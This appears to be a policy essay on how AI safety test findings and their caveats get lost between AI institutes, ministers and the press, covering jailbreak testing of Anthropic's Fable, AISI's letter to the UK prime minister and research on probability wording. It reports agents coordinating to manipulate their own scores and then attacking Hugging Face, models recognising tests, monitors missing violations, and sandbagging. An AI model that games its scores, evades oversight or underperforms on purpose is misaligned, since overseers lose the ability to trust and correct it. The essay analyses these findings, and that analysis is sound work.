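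Three days later, Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but an official who read only Anthropic's statement would not know that a government team thought it was getting close to finding one. Davies's post could also mislead on its own, because a reader might miss the word "sometimes" or forget that the testers were specialists with days to spend on the problem.

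It is unclear whether American officials used AISI's result. Press accounts say Amazon prompted the decision. If they are right, a phone call from an executive had more effect than the relevant evidence AISI had already published, with its conditions stated.

#### What the government relied on

A US official told Axios that the American government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", but this doesn't establish whether it had any results before Lutnick sent the letter. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The government had not published its directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, although Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter.

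Amazon's finding may not have been the main reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Anthropic and the administration were also on bad terms for other reasons, including a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. A report about a bypass could have given officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted. In that case, a better account of the finding's limits might have changed little.

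CAISI and the NSA had more influence later. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem, but the two agencies judged its changes inadequate, and the company made more. It eventually trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well Fable resists other techniques. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, a drawback that advisers can easily leave out when they recommend that a company "strengthen safeguards".

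The public learned of CAISI's view of the result second-hand. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The technology site 9to5Google then attributed that description directly to CAISI's researchers, but applied it only to the new safeguards. The reported praise for the old safeguards is awkward because the government had just forced a product that used them off the market.

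Anthropic's account does not necessarily contradict the US official's, because CAISI could have considered the safeguards strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. But officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports that month, and there is no published CAISI text to compare with either version. When Lutnick confirmed that the controls were over, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). That phrase does not specify what the testers had found or what Anthropic had fixed.

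Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic's proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A scale like this could have helped on 11 June by giving Jassy and Bessent a short list of questions for the researchers. The proposal's first criterion has the same weakness as the phrase "on par" in the 2024 summaries, because a jailbreak can score low if other models are already dangerous.

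### From AISI to Britain's security agencies

No comparable British case is public, and less is known about what AISI passes on. The obvious recipient of its cyber results is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises companies and the public on cyber-attacks. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would draw on the NCSC's expertise, work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

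Security bodies and other departments can commission work from AISI's red team, so some findings are answers to questions the reader asked. An agency that asked whether a model can help with a particular kind of attack is less likely to mistake the answer for a general verdict. The Home Office officials who helped word AISI's safeguard tests in 2024 would have known what those tests covered without reading the methods chapter.

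The NCSC also has information that AISI's testers may lack, such as which criminal groups are active and how well British networks withstand them. AISI judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web. That finding only compares models, so to advise a hospital, the NCSC has to add its own view of who could get hold of such a model and what they would attack. The NCSC can then leave out the pass rate and the token budget, because the hospital's IT manager doesn't need them. The manager still needs to know whether the advice assumes that criminals already have the model.

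Caveats are probably more easily lost in a classified assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, long part of the Cabinet Office, combines material from several agencies into assessments for ministers. If its analysts use an AISI result, they have to combine it with secret reports on what hostile states intend to do. An AISI researcher without the right clearance can't read the finished text, and so can't point out a sentence that overstates the result. No public document describes how the analysts deal with this. They could send the researcher only the sentences about the test, if those sentences revealed nothing secret.

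### Between governments

Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 to run joint tests, share information about models' abilities and risks, and consider exchanging staff. Their AI institutes both had access to Claude and o1 when they tested the models later that year. Shared access is safer than sending a finished report, because the people who receive a surprising score can run the model themselves.

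The institutes' international network has also held joint exercises, mainly on testing methods. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried out Meta's Llama 3.1, which was already public, on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. The July 2025 exercise dealt with AI agents, whose scores depend even more on the tools and time that testers allow. The members mostly shared advice on testing. This helps officials recognise that another country's score may not be comparable with their own, but it doesn't help a minister decide anything about a new model.

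In September 2026 the White House reportedly changed the order in which the two governments see new models. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

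Kelly's article shows how quickly a condition can be lost in reporting. It opens with the claim that AISI "won't be granted access" to the models, but later describes a request to wait until the American review was over. It also counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, which makes the company sound responsible for something the White House had asked for. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions before publication.

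The official's claim about past policy is hard to assess. AISI and the US government both tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. That is consistent with an "America first" rule only if the American testers had the model before AISI did, and Anthropic did not say in its statement who received it first.

A short delay would do little harm if AISI still had time to test before release. If the American review lasted until launch day, AISI couldn't find problems while the developer could still fix them privately. British ministers would then depend on what the US government chose to share. If CAISI sent its full technical report, AISI's researchers could understand the results, but they couldn't rerun a doubtful test or try a longer time limit. If the NSA sent only a judgement based on its classified benchmark, the researchers might not know which tasks the model had attempted.

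Conner also notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments. The two institutes did publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so they can still work together on Chinese models. For American models, AISI could ask CAISI to send the test conditions and error bars with every result, even when the tasks have to stay secret.

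## How ministers have restated findings in public

Most advice that passes between agencies and governments is secret, but ministers' statements are public. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and read out parts of a letter from AISI's directors. Number 10 published the letter that afternoon, along with a press release. For once, outsiders could compare a leader's account of official advice with the advice itself.

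The directors combined AISI's findings with figures from AI companies and an outside assessment to give a judgement about where AI is heading. Some caveats could therefore have disappeared before they started writing.

### What the directors told Burnham

de Zoete and Burnikell wrote four pages, twice the length AISI allows job applicants for a practice ministerial briefing. They began with the claim that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. If AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, that would be recursive self-improvement, and the directors called it "highly uncertain" whether this could happen.

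According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They ended by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is under way.

Several organisations produced the figures in the letter. The last row of the table comes from Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), and the other rows come from a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

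| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day early in 2026 | OpenAI |
| Agents complete almost half of OpenAI's research tasks lasting several hours without human help | OpenAI |
| AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic |
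| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using internal company data |
| People read about 50 of roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitor flagged | Apparently Anthropic |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of runs, although the testers tried to disguise this | AISI |
| As a monitor of another model, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could read that model's reasoning | Unclear |
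| The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone doubled every eight months, and by February in under five | AISI |

AISI's own figures cover how models behave in tests and how well they can hack. The figures on how fast AI is speeding up AI research come from the companies and from METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models. The directors' main worry, that AI will advance faster than people can control it, depends heavily on those outside figures.

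The companies also decide what to count. Anthropic's 26% depends on what counts as AI "leading" a piece of research, and OpenAI's six days of agent work may include output that its researchers later throw away. Both companies have a reason to report fast progress because investors like it, although governments could also use the same numbers as a reason to regulate them.

AISI's 85% figure casts some doubt on its other results, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The monitoring result is odd because the extra information made GPT-6.2 Astra worse at monitoring. Perhaps the other model's written reasoning made its violations look justified, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

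The letter also described an incident that happened outside testing. In July, according to ai-monitor, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. This is better evidence than a test would be that oversight can fail in practice. But one incident at one company doesn't show how often such failures happen.

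### How "twice as fast" lost its conditions

The claim that models are improving twice as fast appears to come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and documents for this assessment. Its UK head, White (2026), later summarised the result for MPs, saying the company was probably making its models better at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, "with substantial uncertainty", that most of the acceleration was due to AI doing research and development.

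*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide range around the estimate, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic would make a year's progress in about nine months at the low end and four months at the high end. A government planning new safety rules would have much less time at the high end.

According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, models are improving about twice as fast because of AI. The account omits the range, the restriction to well-specified tasks, and the fact that METR assessed only Anthropic. It also attributes all of the acceleration to AI instead of most of it. A prime minister who heard the figure in this form would have no reason to ask whether it also applied to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

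Readers of METR's full report can't check it properly either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical, citing METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's coming stock-market listing. These are reasons to want to see the evidence, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

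The redactions also came up at the Liaison Committee, where Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted evidence about how it uses AI "to keep AI safe", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). METR's report was about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so Byrne misdescribed it even though he was pursuing the company over it.

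On 4 December White refused to give Byrne's committee the redacted material, because it could help other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request seems reasonable, since commercial secrecy is a better argument against publication than against showing the report to a committee in private. If AISI's directors hadn't seen the redacted evidence either, they were passing the prime minister a conclusion that nobody in government could check.

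### One judgement, from the letter to the press

In their central sentence, the directors write that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that, on the current course, AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, with potentially significant harm. The sentence gives no probability, so one reader could reasonably take it to mean a chance of one in ten and another two in three.

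#### Burnham's reading

Burnham read this sentence to the committee in full, including "highly uncertain". He also read out the passage in which the directors called recursive self-improvement highly uncertain. Parliament therefore heard the caveats from the prime minister himself, which is unusual enough to deserve credit.

Between the two passages, he added that "it would appear" that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed the second half of that remark to AISI's letter.

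Byrne's transcript suggests that the words are very probably Burnham's own rather than the letter's. The quotation from the letter ends before the remark, and by then Burnham had addressed Byrne by his first name. After the remark, he said he would quote "another part of the letter". Reuters also left out his "It would appear".

The attribution matters because readers will take a statement from AISI as a finding. Burnham's remark is a plausible inference from the letter's figures, since AI's share of Anthropic's research has grown quickly. But a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't show how far away full automation is. The remaining tasks may be the hardest, and the directors weren't sure AI could ever do all of them.

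#### The No 10 release

The Prime Minister's Office left "highly uncertain" out of its press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Officials instead wrote, still cautiously, that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves little or no human input, and that this "would be a tipping point". But in a prepared statement further down the same page, Burnham said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

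The release also describes a different risk. In their central sentence, the directors worried that AI would outpace human oversight, which could happen even if people were still involved in building it. The tipping point in the release is recursive self-improvement, about which the directors separately expressed equally strong doubt. Someone who read only the release would think the world was heading for recursive self-improvement, which AISI isn't sure is possible.

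AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. The release mentions only that progress could speed up. AISI's staff are unlikely to have written the primer in a few hours, which suggests that the directors expected publicity when they wrote their letter.

#### Press reports

Journalists had Burnham's words before they had the letter. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) is timestamped 2.58 pm, the release 3.14 pm and the letter 3.24 pm. A reporter on a deadline would have started from the prime minister's version. That evening No 10 also published Burnham's two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

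Self and The Straits Times both kept the words "highly uncertain" when they quoted the directors' central sentence. The phrase is in the middle of the sentence, so a journalist would have to remove it deliberately. The same is true of the conditions in the Kimi K3 assessment.

Writers who used their own words changed more:

- AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), a rewrite of a Reuters report, told readers that AISI had made a "finding" that recursive self-improvement had sped up a lot. Burnham had said only that the prospect of it was closer.
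- ai-monitor gave the letter's core message as the claim that control mechanisms no longer keep pace with AI. The directors had written that this "could" happen.
- Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, a Danish newspaper article, appeared under a headline about the letter sending shivers down people's spines. The line below it warned that the people behind AI risk losing control.
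- Woollacott called the letter "research". Her headline has AI operating without human control "soon", although the directors' central sentence sets no date.

Woollacott also presented AISI's figures on cyber tasks as the basis for Burnham's warning about AI that builds itself. The figures are relevant to hacking, but a model can get much better at breaking into computers without getting better at designing its successor.

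At least one change made the letter sound less alarming. The AI-generated summary that The Straits Times printed above the Reuters story changed "no reliable evidence" that safety techniques will be adequate to "no reliable proof". A lack of reliable evidence is a more serious problem than a lack of proof, because few safety measures come with proof.

These few reports can't show how the press handles such letters in general. But ai-monitor, which gave more of the letter's figures than the others, left out the uncertainty about the letter's conclusion. Readers would probably trust its report more because of the figures.

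### The cyber-attack on the benefits department

Burnham's claim about a recent cyber-attack on DWP also changed in this way. Number 10 wrote that investigations were continuing but that the attack's speed and nature "suggested it was enabled by AI tools". Self reported near the top of his story that Burnham had "confirmed" the use of AI, and gave the more careful version further down. Woollacott called the incident an "AI-fuelled attack".

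Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because criminals have used ordinary automated tools for years. The investigators may have had better evidence that they couldn't publish. Still, the wording of the release left them room to conclude that AI wasn't involved, which would surprise someone who had read the phrase "AI-fuelled".

Burnham told the committee that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks "were reported" to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times wrote that there "were more" such attacks, without saying that the figure counted reports. Reports can rise because attacks increase, but also because victims have learned to look for signs of AI or the centre has started asking about it. Burnham didn't give the totals either, and a rise from five reports to six would mean much less than one from 500 to 600.

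### What a prime minister may add

Much of what Burnham said beyond AISI's letter was about what the country should do, which is his job as prime minister to decide. He called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and using AI for good. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

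AISI could not have tested any of this. Burnham was stating a principle when he said that humans must always retain control over AI, so his statement needs no caveat about sample size. But later evidence could disprove the claim that the world is approaching a tipping point. A minister who makes that kind of claim should also report the uncertainty in the advice.

"Dangerous" is partly a political judgment and partly a factual claim. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question for elected politicians. But the word also implies that harm is reasonably likely, and the directors were very unsure about that.

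The release also overstates how unexpected AI's progress has been, describing it as "much faster than anyone expected". Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed than AISI's directors, puts the acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, so some people had expected something close to this acceleration.

Burnham had sources besides AISI. On 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He told the committee that people in the labs were becoming worried. They may have persuaded him that recursive self-improvement was closer than AISI's directors were willing to write, and he was free to believe them. But Number 10 attributed its warning to his conversations with both AISI and the lab leaders, so a reader can't tell how much of it AISI would endorse. Any new rules would also restrict or benefit the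 lab leaders.

The strongest defence of the release is that a short public statement cannot include everything, and that anyone could read the full letter ten minutes later. Publishing the letter was the best thing Number 10 did for accuracy. When the export controls on Fable ended, nobody could compare a public statement with the full text in this way.

Burnham could have included AISI's uncertainty in a sentence of about the same length: "AISI is highly uncertain how far this will go, and I think we should act before we know." That arguably makes a better case, because the directors had warned that clear proof might come too late, which makes their uncertainty a reason to prepare early. By leaving it out, Number 10 gave up that argument and made the prime minister easier to attack if progress slows.

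### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together results from its tests of many models. Ministers had more time to prepare their account of it than Burnham had with the letter. In the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials chose to highlight a result about safeguards. The time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

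The comparison measures how long AISI's specialists took to find a jailbreak, so it doesn't mean that models give 40 times fewer harmful answers. If finding a jailbreak once took ten minutes, it would now take six hours and 40 minutes. That is a real obstacle for a curious teenager, but a skilled criminal could do it in less than a working day and then share the method with people who have no skill.

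Officials included the most important caveat, which was that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied between companies. They immediately added that "huge strides are being made". Both statements are accurate, but a minister who needs one line for an interview would find the 40-fold improvement much easier to say.

Less than a year later, the directors wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The two documents may partly be about different risks, so this isn't necessarily a change of mind. The 40-fold figure concerns safeguards that stop users from misusing a model. The directors were also worried about models that act against the wishes of the people running them, which blocking users' requests would not prevent. A minister who cited the 40-fold figure in response to that worry would be quoting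 an accurate number that doesn't support their conclusion.

#### Caveats in a single word

Some of the report's caveats are only a few words long. For example, AISI describes its tests of whether models can do AI research or copy themselves to other computers as "simplified" versions of those tasks. A summary that omits "simplified" makes the results look like a demonstration of the dangerous ability itself.

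The industry body techUK avoided this mistake in its summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The summary reported that models increasingly show some of the abilities needed to copy themselves across the internet but are currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It also gives page numbers, which take up almost no space and could let an official check each claim in the full report within a minute.

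techUK was similarly careful about sandbagging. AISI had found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but had not detected any doing so intentionally during its testing. Its methods for spotting sandbagging might also become less effective as models improve. A shorter summary could easily reduce this to "AISI found no sandbagging", which would be true but would leave out the possibility that AISI had missed it.

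The report also contains figures that AISI did not produce. For example, it puts the gap between the best proprietary models and open-source ones at four to eight months, "according to external data". Without that attribution, the estimate would look like an AISI test result, as METR's doubling figure could in the letter to Burnham.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended tasks in chemistry and biology. It describes these tasks as writing laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. In 2024 the American institute found that Claude performed well below human experts on most of its biology questions. The tests were different, so the two results would not give a minister a reliable measure of progress. Writing a good protocol is also only part of a scientist's job, since someone still has to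 carry out the experiment.

#### From models to criminals

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, used broader language about cyber-attacks in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that this was "now shifting" because new AI models were "becoming capable" of work that once required rare expertise.

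"Becoming capable" fairly describes what AISI's cyber tests show. The claim about criminals needs evidence from real attacks, which AISI's tests can't provide but the National Cyber Security Centre could.

The missing step matters less here than it would in a submission, because the ministers were writing to companies that should improve their defences anyway, and a firm that fixed its software too early would lose little. If the ministers had used the same two sentences to justify banning a model, they would have needed to tell readers how many criminals had actually gained from it.

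## What experiments show about wording and shortening

AISI's directors told Burnham they were "highly uncertain" about their central judgement, which left each reader to guess how likely the bad outcome was. Intelligence analysts have struggled with this problem for decades and have two standard tools for it, a probability scale and a confidence rating. Researchers have tested how people respond to such wording and, more recently, how language models change it when they rewrite a text. None of these experiments showed a minister an AI test result, so their relevance here depends on who the readers were, what they had to decide and what was at stake.

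### Likelihood and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

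A probability scale ties each term to a numerical range so that writer and reader mean the same thing by it. Defence Intelligence developed Britain's scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts. The American ranges come from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203.

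| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
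| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two scales differ most in the middle. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one, which has no "realistic possibility" category. Both scales include "unlikely", but if AISI and CAISI used it in a joint judgement, an official in London who looked it up would find about 25–35%, while one in Washington would find a range that goes up to 45%.

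Both standards apply to intelligence analysts, so they don't bind the two institutes. But the NSA has to follow ICD 203, and British intelligence analysts who use an AISI result in an assessment are supposed to use the yardstick. So the person who chooses the word "likely" may never have seen the test.

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That argument is weaker for AI tests, which produce numbers, but it still applies to judgements about harm, which no test measured.

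A confidence rating is a separate statement of how good the basis for a judgement is. Analysts choose from PHIA's ratings of high, moderate and low by considering their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a sentence or two on the source and effect of the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

Suppose an analyst thinks a criminal gang is likely to use a new AI model in a major attack this year, because gangs used earlier models. The analyst might have low confidence in this estimate if the only evidence about earlier attacks came from two informants and the new model was a week old. "Likely" is the best estimate, and "low confidence" means that one more report could change it. American assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion relied on similarly questionable informants, and a reader who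 saw only the likelihood would not have known this.

The two scales are partly linked. The National Intelligence University (NIU), which trains American analysts, gives the example of judging with moderate confidence that an invasion "probably" will happen, which makes sense. But NIU calls it nonsensical to say the invasion "almost certainly" will happen and then admit to low confidence. Someone with such thin evidence has no good reason to rule out nearly every alternative.

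ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A sentence such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread, especially for a reader who stops after "high confidence".

It is unclear how closely analysts follow these rules. Under PHIA's common standards, British analysts should use the yardstick and explain any other probability wording. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that US analysts seldom consult the ICD 203 scale, and that the best advice is often given in an email or phone call, where a seven-point scale rarely fits. The argument is based on the writer's experience, not a count, but a scale would be just as hard to apply to AI advice passed on by word of mouth.

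### Where a probability fits badly

A probability has to be attached to a statement that will turn out to be true or false, such as "Criminals will use this model to shut down a British hospital before 2028." Anyone can check that statement in 2028, and an institute that made many such forecasts could find out whether the events it called "likely" happened 55% to 75% of the time.

A test can capture part of hacking ability and miss the rest, and no future event will settle how much it captured. An official who wrote that the Cybench result was "likely to be valid" would therefore be attaching a precise probability range to a vague claim.

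Testers can turn some of their doubts into forecasts. For o1, they could have written that the released version was likely to solve more than 18 of the 40 challenges if they doubled the message limit, then checked this with another run. But rerunning the challenges would not show whether such hacking puzzles resemble real attacks.

That doubt fits better in the explanation that accompanies a confidence rating, because a minister can't tell from "low confidence" alone in which direction the test might be wrong. o1 had trouble with software tools, so it might have been more capable than its score suggested, whereas the gap between puzzles and real attacks could make the score look either too alarming or too reassuring. PHIA requires an explanation of an uncertainty's effect as well as its source, so an official would have to state the direction of the possible error.

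### How readers understand the terms

The UN climate panel also ties its terms to numbers, with "very likely" meaning a probability of at least 90%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the panel had in mind. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely".

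This happened even though readers could consult the panel's table of definitions. Another group, who saw the numerical range beside the term in each sentence, gave answers closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms. An earlier American experiment by Budescu and two colleagues, published in 2009, had similar results.

The readers were members of the public who had nothing to decide and lost nothing if they misunderstood. A minister has more reason to pay attention and can ask an official what "likely" means. But a minister with five minutes for a submission is no more likely to look up a definition than a volunteer with the table at hand, and DWP already assumes in its guidance that nobody reads annexes. Officials who want ministers to know the range that "likely" stands for should therefore print it in the same sentence as the word.

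### Whether numbers change decisions

Officials often object that numbers make a guess look scientific and so encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this claim on 407 national security officials and about 3,000 people recruited online. Most of the officials were American military officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

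In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some saw terms such as "likely", and others saw percentages. Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

Percentages made people more cautious in two of the three samples. The online group supported action less when they saw percentages, by 0.45 points on average. In the main sample of 208 officials, the difference was only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance. In a second sample of 199 officials, who read only one version of the hostage story, support for action fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

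Friedman and colleagues don't know why this happened. One possible reason is that numbers let readers combine the probabilities of each step in a plan. The second sample read that there was a 65% chance that the hostages were at the site and an 80% chance of rescuing them alive if they were. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success. A reader who sees "likely" and "very likely" can't do that calculation, and might think the odds were considerably better.

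These officials resemble a minister more closely than Budescu's volunteers do, since they were experienced people making a choice about risk. But the choice was fictional, and waiting was the obvious cautious option. With an AI model, the developer may release it while the minister waits, and "caution" could mean either leaving the company alone or pressing it to delay. The experiment gives a minister's officials good reason to stop worrying that percentages will cause recklessness, but it doesn't show which way percentages would push a decision about AI.

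The second experiment was less encouraging for people who have to produce the numbers. The 208 officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. The researchers scored each estimate by its squared error, known as a Brier score. If someone gives a statement the probability p, the score is

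(1 − p)² if the statement is true, and p² if it is false.

Officials who used percentages gave extreme estimates more often than officials who used words, and their average score was 14% worse. Lower scores are better. Giving a false statement an 80% chance of being true scores 0.64, and giving it 95% scores 0.90. Most of the difference between the groups came from the weakest forecasters, and it was not statistically significant among the better half.

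An official who has never made forecasts should therefore be wary of writing "90%" in a submission. If they choose a term from the yardstick and print its range beside it, they only have to make a coarse judgement, and the reader still gets a numerical estimate. Training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty. A department could include such training in an induction course.

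### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials may also cut caveats because they fear that an institute that admits doubt will lose its readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, tested whether this happens in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts such as unemployment or migration figures, sometimes with a numerical range and sometimes with a general remark that the true figure could be higher or lower.

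People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This supports giving o1's score with its margin of error rather than a vague "results are preliminary".

The experiments covered the kind of uncertainty that is easiest to state, such as a range around an unemployment rate. A figure with a range still looks useful, but a minister who is told "this test cannot show whether hospitals are at greater risk" may wonder why the government paid for the test. The participants were also judging news, and they faced no consequences if they judged it wrongly. A minister who has to defend a decision in Parliament might react more strongly to doubt, or might be grateful for the warning. Some loss of trust would also be justified if the test was weak.

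### When a language model does the shortening

AISI lets job applicants use AI to write a practice briefing for a minister, so it evidently expects staff to use such tools. There are no public figures on how often officials use them to shorten real submissions on AI tests. The closest evidence on what this shortening would do to caveats comes from science and medicine.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can claim more than its source. The examples about o1 are invented to show what each would look like in a briefing.

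| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From the cases studied to a whole category | "o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking challenges" | "AI models solve hacking challenges" |
| From past to present tense | "o1 needed help with tools" | "o1 needs help with tools" |
| From description to recommendation | "The safeguards failed in our test" | "The developer should strengthen its safeguards" |

Six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to draw such broad conclusions. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

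Peters and Chin-Yee also had medical experts' summaries of the full articles, which were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. They report that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the expert summaries to contain broad generalisations, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a broad generalisation (odds of one to four), an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI figure at about 55%, less than three times as high. The difference is still large, but an official who copied the phrase into a briefing would overstate it.

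Peters and Chin-Yee point out that the human writers were specialists writing for other doctors. They are more like an AISI researcher than a press officer, who has more reason to make a result sound exciting. An AI summary might look better when compared with a press officer's.

#### Newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower question of whether later models' rewrites sound more or less certain than the original sentences. The models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper sentences, among other tasks, and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. The researchers checked this judge against 129 people and found that it agreed with the average human verdict better than a typical individual did. But people agreed with each other only weakly, so many readers would not notice some of the changes the judge identified.

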